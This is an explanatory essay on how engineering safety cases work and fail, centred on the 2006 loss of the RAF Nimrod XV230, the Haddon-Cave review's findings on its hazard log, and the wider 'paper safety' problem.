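# How safety cases fail: the Nimrod review and other lessons

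## What a safety case is and where it can fail

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, medical devices, cars and weapons. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that in Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need one before the authorities will certify them.

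Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their growth to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The Piper Alpha inquiry's first recommendation was that operators submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). British regulations of 1992 made this compulsory offshore.

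People sometimes write, check and accept a safety case that is wrong. To see how, it helps to take one apart.

### The parts of a safety case

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, gives the example of a pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin to patients. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and each term in it needs a definition. A design document specifies the pump, and the user's guide defines routine use, which is the only use the claim covers. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, a legal test explained below.

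The argument connects the top claim to the evidence. Hawkins divides the argument by hazard, claiming that the pump is safe enough if it is safe enough with respect to low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The author then divides each of these smaller claims again until a test result, an analysis or a service record can support it directly. The author also relies on assumptions. For example, a failure rate may hold only if somebody maintains the component on schedule.

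The evidence in a safety case makes its claims probable but does not prove them. A critic can attack a claim or the step that leads to it. Engineers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater.

Most decision makers read a safety case report rather than the full safety case. The report summarises the case at one point in time, but the evidence may sit in many places, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledges in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024).

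### Who writes it, who checks it and who accepts it

The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for the safety of a system and for its safety case. In British military aviation, the term refers more narrowly to a named individual who is personally accountable for the risk.

*Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the standard that Britain's Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts, sets out who is responsible for what. The contractor produces the safety case and appoints an auditor to check that the safety work followed the plan. The ministry may also appoint an independent assessor from an outside organisation to judge more broadly whether the results are correct and fit for purpose. None of them can accept the risk, because only an "accountable person", someone with the authority to make executive decisions about safety, may judge that it is tolerable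 and as low as reasonably practicable.

Offshore, the operator writes the safety case and submits it to a regulator. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought the case was also for the operator. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes his view that it is how the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

The older alternative is prescription, or approval by fixed technical rules. A regulator specifies the solution, such as a type of valve or a thickness of steel, and an inspector checks the product against the rule. According to the Military Aviation Authority, British workplace law before 1974 worked this way, with separate rules for each industry that officials wrote after accidents and could not keep up to date as technology changed. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead. It did not require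 safety cases, but high-risk industries adopted them to show that they met the goals.

This flexibility makes a safety case harder to check than compliance with a rule, because the reader must understand the system well enough to judge the argument. Habli and colleagues cite critics who would rather put the effort into detailed standards for each kind of system. In practice the two approaches mix. A British defence contractor must show in the safety case that the system complies with the relevant regulations. In civil aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this division works because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood setting, which military aircraft often do not.

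### Hazards, risk and ALARP

A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, such as fuel near a hot pipe. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers record both in a hazard log. *SMP11. Hazard Log* (Ministry of Defence, 2022) describes the log as a continually updated record of the hazards, the sequences of events that could turn them into accidents, and what the project has done about each.

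Suppose a firm wants to sell 10,000 portable gas heaters that release their exhaust into the room. The top claim in its safety case is that the heater is acceptably safe for heating a ventilated workshop. The example and all its figures are invented, and the likelihoods are per heater per year.

| Hazard | Worst harm | Likelihood without control | Control | Likelihood with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
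| Carbon monoxide builds up | Death | 1 in 1,000 | Sensor shuts off the gas | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gas leaks from an old hose | Death | 1 in 10,000 | Owner replaces the hose every five years | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Hot grille sets clothing alight | Serious burns | 1 in 1,000 | Wire guard | 1 in 10,000 |

A risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, then sorts the hazards into classes, of which there are three in British practice. The duty holder must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following current codes and good practice is normally enough. Risks between the two are tolerable only if they are ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The firm might put a deadly hazard at 1 in 1,000 in the intolerable class and the same hazard at 1 in 100,000 in the middle one. Where nobody can put a number on a likelihood, the ministry allows a justified estimate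 in words.

ALARP comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the test to its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The duty holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and must reduce it unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

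Most decisions fall in between. If each heater lasts ten years, the firm should expect about ten serious burns over the life of the product. Suppose a deeper guard would prevent five of them and cost £40 a heater, or £400,000 in all. If the firm values each prevented burn at £50,000, the benefit is £250,000, and the guard fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the firm would probably still have to fit it, because a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but it expects duty holders to accept a greater disproportion where the risk is larger.

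Under ALARP, HSE accepts that owners of older plant may not have to bring it up to modern standards, though they may still have to make partial improvements. ALARP also does not mean zero risk. Some accidents will happen even where the duty holder has done everything the law requires, so an accident alone does not show that the safety case was wrong.

### Five places where a case can fail

Someone knocks the heater over and it sets fire to sawdust on the floor, a hazard nobody had entered in the log. The firm argued correctly that it had controlled every hazard it had identified, and its reasoning about the other three may have been flawless. Hawkins includes the same gap in the pump example, where the hazard log omits allergic reactions that earlier pumps had caused. Since nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, he asks for two partial remedies: an argument that competent people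 searched for hazards systematically, and a way for users to report new ones.

A premise can also be false. The firm's figure for carbon monoxide assumes that the sensor fails once in every hundred times it is needed, which lowers the estimated likelihood from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The multiplication is correct, but the supplier measured that failure rate in clean air. In a dusty workshop the sensor fails one time in ten, so the true likelihood is 1 in 10,000. Over the life of the product, the firm should expect about ten potentially fatal build-ups of gas, rather than the one its safety case predicted.

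The real system may also differ from the one in the documents. If the sensor supplier goes out of business and the factory buys a cheaper part without telling the safety engineers, their argument describes a heater that the firm no longer makes. Hawkins gives several examples for the pump: the factory departs from the design document, or users modify the product or use it in ways the guide does not describe. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record the configuration of each item they deliver and to revise the safety case after changes. It concedes that every revision costs money, so somebody has to judge which changes justify one.

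An independent assessor might have caught the sensor problem, but in this version the assessor only confirms that every row of the log has a control, a signature and a reference to a test report, then signs off the case without opening the report. Hawkins thinks independent review should look for challenges that the developers overlooked, including assumptions they never wrote down and contrary evidence from elsewhere. Checking that the paperwork is complete does little to uncover these. He also wants developers to challenge their own argument at each step, because problems found only at a final review are expensive to fix.

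Finally, the decision maker may ignore a sound case. The engineers may write that the heater is safe only in ventilated workshops, and the sales director may still market it for bedrooms. A better argument would not prevent this, since the engineers have already stated the limit correctly. The Ministry of Defence tells its project teams to ask how users will learn of such a limit, who will enforce it, and whether the limit creates new hazards. It also warns them against rushing these questions to meet a project milestone.

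One accident can involve several of these failures. The clean-air figure was a false premise, and it reached the customer because the assessor did not check what it was based on.

### What an accident-free record can show

The heater firm might also argue from experience that an earlier model has sold for years and nobody has died. Engineers and managers give weight to such records, and there is a simple way to work out how much they deserve.

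Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, that the trials are independent, and that *n* of them have passed without a failure. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They reminded the surgeons that a complication absent from a series can still happen.

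If an aircraft type has flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire, and each hour counts as one trial, the upper bound on the rate is 3/300,000, or one fire in 100,000 flying hours. If the fleet flies 10,000 hours a year, its record is compatible with losing an aircraft to fire every ten years on average. Even if the true rate were one fire in 300,000 hours, the fleet would have had a 37% chance of a clean record so far. To support a target of one fire in a million hours from experience alone, the fleet would need three million hours without a fire, or 300 years of flying at this pace.

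The rule gives a pessimistic limit and should not serve as a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds. But the rule also assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. An aircraft that ages, acquires new equipment or takes on new missions breaks that assumption, and the true risk may then exceed the bound.

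When a legacy system, one designed before current safety requirements, is in service without a safety case, the Ministry of Defence's procedure starts from the expectation that people have already identified most of its hazards, and probably all. That is reasonable for hazards that cause frequent trouble, but long service is weak evidence that people have identified a hazard that destroys one aircraft in several hundred thousand flying hours.

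### Failures with and without a formal safety case

Three well-documented failures happened under formal safety case regimes. One is the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006. Leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The others are the British Army's Ajax armoured vehicle and the 2009 blowout at the Montara oil field off Australia.

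In other cases, a different kind of safety assessment served the same purpose. NASA relied on its own hazard analyses and launch reviews for the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant relied on an estimate of the highest likely tsunami. American offshore rules did not require a safety case for the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The Boeing 737 MAX went through aircraft certification, in which Boeing's own engineers did much of the assessment. Uber and Cruise tested automated cars on public roads based on their own safety arguments.

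These failures are still informative because in each of them somebody concluded from evidence that a system was safe enough, and somebody with authority acted on that conclusion. A missed hazard or a false premise does the same damage whether or not the document is called a safety case. Comparing failures with and without a formal safety case also helps to separate causes, because the format cannot be the whole explanation for a failure that occurs in both. It is much harder to tell whether a safety case would have prevented the accidents that happened without one.

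## Nimrod XV230: the fire and the safety case that missed it

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley developed from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to join the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. By 2006 the RAF was also flying Nimrods over Afghanistan to carry out surveillance for troops fighting the Taliban.

On 2 September 2006 XV230 refuelled in mid-air from a TriStar tanker and turned towards its operating area. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives a timeline of what happened next. Eleven minutes after the refuelling, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull and the cabin had lost pressure. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned for Kandahar, sent a Mayday and began to descend.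 Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Soon afterwards a Harrier pilot several thousand feet above reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave explained in 2017 that the crew had no means of fighting the fire because it burned in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic suppression system.

An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated the loss for seven months. The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes. The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the aircraft's safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish".

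### How fuel reached a hot pipe

Enemy forces near the crash site cut the ground examination short. Investigators brought back photographs and recording equipment, but most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the Board could identify only the most likely cause. According to the Ministry of Defence's announcement (carried by WiredGov, 2007), escaped fuel ignited on a hot pipe in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near the join between wing and fuselage. The fuel probably reached the pipe through a gap between two types of insulation.

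Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the cross-feed duct, which carried engine air at about 400 degrees, ignited the fuel. The Board had thought the fuel as likely to have come from a leaking pipe coupling as from an overflow during refuelling, but new evidence led him to favour the overflow. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the fuel probably left the No. 1 tank through a blow-off valve just forward of the dry bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and came in again through joints and seals.

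If that is right, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and nothing on the aircraft broke. The authority considers it at least as likely as not that no part failed. In his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave called the loss "a pure technical failure", which is misleading if it suggests a broken component.

The danger came from the placement of parts and built up through three modifications over 20 years. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from a running engine to restart one that the crew had shut down in flight. SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, notes that the duct ran through the bottom of the dry bay, close to fuel pipes. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a supplementary conditioning pack, an extra air-conditioning unit that drew its air through the same duct, so the duct was now routinely hot throughout a flight. In about 1989 British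 Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, replacing an installation that *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, dates to 1982. This created a new way for fuel to escape, a short distance upstream of a pipe hot enough to ignite it.

Engineers call this a zonal hazard. *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) defines it as an unsafe interaction between two systems that arises from how far apart they are. Engineers who check the fuel system and the hot-air system separately can find nothing wrong with either, so someone also has to examine the compartment the systems share.

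The RAF had a warning in November 2004, when the duct to the conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to what appears to be an extract from the official inquiry, posted in the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod Information*, the escaping hot air damaged the face of the No. 7 fuel tank, control cables and wiring. It also damaged seals, which made fuel couplings leak. The hot-air system could therefore both cause a fuel leak and ignite the fuel. Corrosion had weakened the duct unnoticed because the RAF had no maintenance policy for it, and no sensor would have warned a crew of a hot-air leak there. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call". The Nimrod's safety case was still unfinished when it happened.

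### Hazard H73

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's safety case had started the year before. The aircraft had already been in service for three decades, so the people writing it had to argue that a 1960s design with later additions was safe enough. The work continued until 2005 and cost about £400,000, according to Aerossurance.

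Haddon-Cave divided the safety case into three phases, according to the summary reprinted by Parallel Project Training. BAE Systems, which had absorbed the Nimrod's manufacturers, analysed the hazards and wrote the reports in Phases 1 and 2, then presented the results at handover meetings in 2004. In the third phase, the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the fleet's support, classified the hazards that BAE Systems had left. QinetiQ, a privatised defence technology company, was the independent adviser throughout.

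Hazard H73 in the log was a catastrophic fire started by the cross-feed duct. BAE Systems' engineers had therefore thought of this kind of accident at least two years before it destroyed XV230, but they did not assess it properly. At the end of Phase 2, H73 was "Open" (work on it was unfinished) and "Unclassified" (nobody had given it a risk class).

H73 was one of many unresolved hazards. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and for many of them the reports only vaguely recommended further work. These percentages don't measure how much of the risk remained, because an unclassified hazard could be trivial or could destroy the aircraft.

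The project team then classified H73 as "Tolerable". Its leader, George Baber, told the coroner's inquest that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grading would have led to further action, Army Technology reported. The Board of Inquiry listed an "overly optimistic" classification of this hazard among the contributing factors, according to FlightGlobal.

Sources differ on when the team made this judgement. A BBC report of Baber's evidence, reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, places it at a meeting in August 2004. Haddon-Cave placed it after BAE Systems had handed over its work. If the team decided in August, it should have reopened the question in November, when the duct burst on XV227. If it decided later, it chose "Tolerable" even though that incident had already happened.

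### What the safety case got wrong about the aircraft

A fire could take hold in the dry bay only if there was fuel, a surface hot enough to ignite it, and no way of putting the fire out. The safety case contained reassuring claims on each point. The Military Aviation Authority later compared these claims with the aircraft.

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
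| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was absent from some sections |
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the bay | The bay had neither detection nor suppression |

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the stated leak rate was too low. At one leak per million hours, the RAF would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks, which means keeping about 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The gap is smaller if the rate was for each coupling, because an aircraft has many. Most leaks presumably also happened well away from a hot duct. Even so, the authority judges the figure far too optimistic, and the fleet's records were enough to test it.

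Errors like these multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that fuel enters the bay once in 10,000 flying hours, that the duct is hot for 2% of the flight, that the insulation fails to protect one time in ten, and that the suppression system fails one time in ten. The estimated rate of uncontrolled fires is

1/10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 50 million hours.

Now let the duct be hot all the time and remove the suppression system:

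1/10,000 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 in 100,000 hours.

The second rate is 500 times the first, although the assumptions about leaks and insulation are the same. An analyst using words instead of numbers would make the same mistake by moving from "possible" to "improbable". The authority believed the claim about fire suppression may have done further damage, because anyone who accepted it had less reason to think hard about the fire.

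The claim about engine start reads like a description of the Nimrod before 1979, when the duct had no conditioning pack to feed. People can copy a claim from one document to the next long after the aircraft has changed. This is a particular risk with legacy systems, because the people writing their safety cases start with decades of old documents. Haddon-Cave endorsed the advice of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, who thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that the designers should have written at the time. They preferred to start from operations, where the risk arises.

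Flight crews would have known that the duct was hot in flight, and ground crews knew how often couplings leaked. The RAF also had earlier reports of fuel leaving the blow-off valve during refuelling and re-entering the fuselage further back. But the project team did not make sure BAE Systems involved these people enough. According to Haddon-Cave, nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped draw up the safety case, and very few there knew it existed.

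*DesCert* offers a different diagnosis, that no evaluator could find all the flaws in an argument that covered every source of failure in full, and that the Nimrod's safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition must not meet outside the combustion chamber. The history of H73 gives this some support, since a hazard that could kill everyone on board sat in the log unclassified. An engineer applying the simple rule would have looked at the dry bay, but would have caught the overflow only by also asking where fuel might travel once it was outside the aircraft.

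That limit matters for Haddon-Cave's central claim, that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The log listed the duct as a source of ignition but did not identify the overflow as a source of fuel. If the project team had taken H73 seriously but responded only by replacing couplings, XV230 might still have burned. If it had stopped crews using the duct in flight, or insulated it completely, the escaping fuel would have been much less likely to ignite, wherever it came from. The claim is plausible on the whole, but it depends on how the team would have responded to H73.

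### Thirty years without this fire

Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who held this belief had little reason to investigate the aircraft, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete.

The 3/*n* rule for accident-free records gives a measure of how much 30 years could tell them. Count each year of the whole fleet's flying as one trial, and suppose that no year had brought a fire of this kind. With so few trials it is better to use the exact equation behind the rule, solved for the upper bound *p*:

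*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 30 the upper bound is 9.5%, so the record was compatible with a nearly one-in-ten chance each year of losing an aircraft and its crew in this way. At that rate, the chance of at least one such loss in the next five years is 1 − 0.905⁵, or 39%.

Even this gives too much weight to the record, because the fleet's condition had changed over those 30 years. When work on the safety case began in 2001, Nimrods had flown with the permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 years. For *n* = 12, the upper bound is 22% a year. The aircraft were also getting older, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq soon increased the demands on them.

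The true chance may have been much lower, but people relied on the record to rule out a serious risk, and it could not do that.

The 30 years had not been free of accidents either. The Military Aviation Authority lists three earlier losses: one Nimrod suffered several bird strikes, one stalled too low to recover, and the crew of another ditched it in the sea after a fire they could not suppress. The causes were different from XV230's, but the third loss should have made people careful about the words "flown successfully". Haddon-Cave described how fuel leaks stopped causing alarm in the 1970s and 1980s. He used the term normalization of deviance, which means coming to accept repeated departures from a design's expected behaviour as normal. Each leak that did not start a fire made the next one seem less important, although it also showed that the fuel system was failing to contain the fuel.

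### The author, the customer and the adviser

BAE Systems had reasons to want a finished and reassuring safety case. It was selling the work to the ministry and judging design decisions that its predecessors had made. A long list of open hazards would have meant more work and a disappointed customer, and might have raised doubts about the company's engineering.

Haddon-Cave also found misconduct. In the summary reprinted by Parallel Project Training, he concluded that the company planned and managed the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners. At the handover meetings, the company gave the misleading impression that the task was complete, and it "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. He held three of its managers primarily responsible: the chief airworthiness engineer, the task leader, and the flight systems and avionics manager.

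The project team could have discovered the gap by reading the reports. Haddon-Cave found that it had not read them carefully or checked the work in any other way, and wrote that it had "outsourced its thinking". It had given management of the safety case to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and it did not follow its own safety management plan. It then signed off BAE Systems' work and itself misclassified H73.

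QinetiQ was there to catch such mistakes, but it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the company's reports. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". QinetiQ failed partly because nobody had settled what it was supposed to do. The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ never asked for its role to be clarified. Its sign-off was worse than none, because it gave the ministry false assurance that an outsider had checked the work.

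Each party relied on somebody who had not done the checking, though it can be reasonable for a customer to rely on an expert contractor, or for a busy official to rely on an independent adviser. BAE Systems knew the most about what was missing and had the strongest reason not to disclose it.

The manufacturer holds the drawings and understands the design, so a military team that wrote the safety case alone would have to buy in that knowledge or do without it. Some older evidence, however, supports the view that the ministry should never have let a contractor write the case. Haddon-Cave quoted a railway inspector who had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that safety cases by outside consultants were "completely ineffective".

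Both BAE Systems and the ministry's own project team mishandled H73. In 2017 Haddon-Cave told an audience of nuclear engineers that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case to the manufacturer. His own review is more accurate, stating that BAE Systems carried out two phases and the project team the third. The project team made the final misjudgement when it classified H73 as "Tolerable". A rule banning contractors from writing safety cases would have prevented the misleading handover, but it would have left the same team in charge.

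### Budget cuts and reorganisation

The project team did this work while the ministry was cutting costs and reorganising. Haddon-Cave's chapter on the subject, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, begins with the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, in which the government set out to modernise the armed forces and save money. The ministry then faced a 3% budget cut between 2000 and 2003 and an assumed efficiency saving of 3% a year until 2004. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported equipment in service, had to reduce its output costs by 20% by 2005/06.

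Managers pursued the savings through repeated reorganisations, merging bodies that had served the army, navy and air force separately, moving staff into project teams and transferring work to industry. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and lost its Inspectorate of Flight Safety and its full airworthiness audits. It also removed a level of senior officers from the chain that delegated responsibility for airworthiness. Baber, who was directly below that level, told the review that he felt "abandoned" when it went. A former senior officer recalled that by 2004 getting ahead depended on being on top of one's budget, rather than on top of airworthiness as it had in earlier days.

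At the start of this period, in July 1998, an airworthiness review team warned the ministry that the Nimrod fleet was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. The team described this as getting "a quart out of a pint pot" and called for highly attentive management. According to notes of a meeting that September, officials dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns at RAF Kinloss ten years later.

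The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but delays in buying its successor, the MRA4, meant the old aircraft had to keep flying, which added to the strain. Haddon-Cave thought that without those delays, XV230 would probably have been scrapped or stripped for conversion before the accident.

Haddon-Cave called the organisational pressures a significant causal factor in the error over H73. He found that Baber and a colleague, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, gave the safety case less attention because they were preoccupied with savings and change, and that weaker oversight meant fewer people to notice. He thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them. He also acknowledged that reform of defence procurement was long overdue.

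The evidence for the pressure is strong, since the targets and the abolished posts are on record. The evidence linking it to one entry in a hazard log is weaker and rests largely on what people said years later. Cuts at the ministry do not explain why BAE Systems concealed unfinished work, or why QinetiQ signed reports it had not read. Aerossurance, whose account is generally sympathetic to the review, says Haddon-Cave did not justify well his emphasis on "business" principles when he compared the Nimrod with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The pressure probably made it more likely that someone would classify a hazard carelessly and that nobody would notice, without making either inevitable.

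### Disputes over the findings

BAE Systems first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined," in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is strictly true, because the wreckage is gone, but it does little to rebut the criticism of the safety case. Even if XV230 had landed safely, the bay would still have lacked a suppression system and 40% of the hazards would still have been open.

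BAE Systems also apologised "unreservedly" in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the review. It acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes between 2001 and 2004 and accepted full responsibility for them. This is narrower than the review's findings, because BAE admitted misapplying its procedures but not misleading a customer on purpose. Haddon-Cave had described BAE as "a company in denial" throughout his work, as quoted in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. QinetiQ asked for time to study the report. It later appointed a former High Court judge to oversee an internal investigation, according to a company announcement reposted as *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*.

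The coroner at the inquest had been harsher than Haddon-Cave in some respects. He accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommended grounding the fleet until the ministry had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected both points and disagreed with the coroner about the fuel source. He thought the coroner had misunderstood the ALARP test, and he blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

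The coroner's broader worry had some basis, at least for the period before the accident. The Military Aviation Authority accepts that the safety case had not reduced the fleet's risks to ALARP. Whether the RAF needed to ground the aircraft after the accident is a separate question, because by then it had introduced new safety measures. The Herald still complained that another ten months passed before overseas operations stopped so that engineers could replace the hot-air ducts.

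Another criticism is that Haddon-Cave started his history too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, traces the decline of airworthiness to a policy that RAF supply managers developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. It says that successive audits through the 1990s warned that the policy was running the system down. The page argues that Haddon-Cave had this evidence but left it out and dated the failures from 1998. It also defends Baber, arguing that he should have inherited a safety case under continuous review but instead had to commission one, which was more than his predecessors had done.

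The page attaches the 1998 airworthiness report but not the earlier policy or most of the audits, so a reader cannot check the central claim from it. Some of Haddon-Cave's material supports the claim, however. Couplings were already leaking about 30 times a year in 1988, and British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment about a year later. The 1998 review team endorsed concerns that flight safety staff had raised over the previous two years, before the defence review could have had any effect. The cuts after 1998 probably made an existing weakness worse. An earlier starting date would spread the blame more widely among senior officers, but it would not make the work of 2001 to 2005 any better. It only partly helps Baber, because Haddon-Cave criticised how Baber's team managed and checked the safety case it had commissioned.

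Haddon-Cave named ten people: five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. Blackburn's *A report that must inaugurate reform* remarked that it was unusual to identify culpable individuals. The defence secretary had asked Haddon-Cave to assess where responsibility lay, and a report that blamed only "the system" would have let people who signed documents without reading them escape individual blame. But Haddon-Cave also argued that the system had overloaded some of the ten and removed their supervisors.

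The objection is strongest for the two most senior officers, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, who ran the Defence Logistics Organisation one after the other. Cowan announced the 20% target in 2000, but his job was to carry out the government's plan to combine the three services' logistics, as The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* notes. No minister was among the ten. Other people made many decisions between the savings target and the entry for H73. Naming the managers at BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ is easier to defend, because they had a specific duty to get the safety case right and the chance to correct it before they signed.

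## Paperwork in place of safety: the review's wider criticism

Haddon-Cave saw the Nimrod's safety case as part of a wider problem. He listed twelve faults in military safety cases and, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes, said that "a significant proportion" of the ministry's cases had them. He called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that declare a system safe without making it safer. He repeated the list in his 2017 speech to nuclear engineers.

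### How paperwork lets a hazard through

Many of the safety cases were long, repetitive and hard to understand, and cost far more than the risks justified. Writers sometimes added pages to justify an invoice, or to give the report what Haddon-Cave called a "thud factor". Readers who give up on a report miss any false statements in the part they haven't read. Length also makes people more likely to sign a report without studying it, though it does not excuse those who did so with the Nimrod reports.

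The cases also gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer has 50 hours to check a case that lists 300 hazards, five of which could destroy the aircraft. If the reviewer divides the time equally, each hazard gets ten minutes. Spending half the time on those five would give each of them five hours, enough to check the claims against maintenance records.

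For older aircraft, engineers often based the safety case on decades-old design papers and assessed the aircraft as designed. This left out corrosion, worn seals and changes in how crews used the equipment. Consultants wrote many of these cases, and some may never have seen the type of aircraft. A consultant working from drawings is unlikely to discover a hazard that comes from daily practice. After the loss of XV230, Sir Clive Loader, the RAF's commander-in-chief, argued that any review of the Nimrod's safety case must involve air and ground crews, because they know most about how the aircraft flies and have the greatest personal interest in its safety.

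Other safety cases existed only because the rules required them. Their writers followed a standard format and tended to reach the answer that the customer or designer wanted. In some consultancies, secretaries prepared the documents. The writers set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, when they should have asked what could make it unsafe. People will fill in a template's section on fire even if nobody has inspected the compartment.

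Audits rarely exposed these faults because auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process, and an obsolete safety case with a false leak rate can still have all the required signatures. After approval, many cases sat on a shelf or in a database that front-line staff could not easily access, so a mechanic who found a leak might not know that it contradicted the hazard log.

Haddon-Cave's inquiry centred on one accident, so his list is better evidence of how these faults do damage than of how often they do.

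### Earlier warnings

In the mid-1990s, *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, already described safety cases as becoming larger, more complex and more costly. It attributed this to more complex systems and to certification standards that required more detailed analysis. Some of this growth was legitimate, since a more complex system has more ways to fail.

Lord Cullen had recommended safety cases after Piper Alpha. He encountered the problem when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash, in which two trains collided in west London and 31 people died. By Haddon-Cave's account, Cullen found that rail safety cases tended to be bureaucratic, that operators relied too much on outside experts, and that companies wrote the cases mainly to satisfy the regulations. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told Cullen that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom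 asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Entec, a firm Cullen had commissioned to report on the subject, thought employees would be more committed to a safety case they had helped to produce. Senior executives told Cullen they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. On length, Cullen thought a safety case needed only to identify the methods used and where to find the details.

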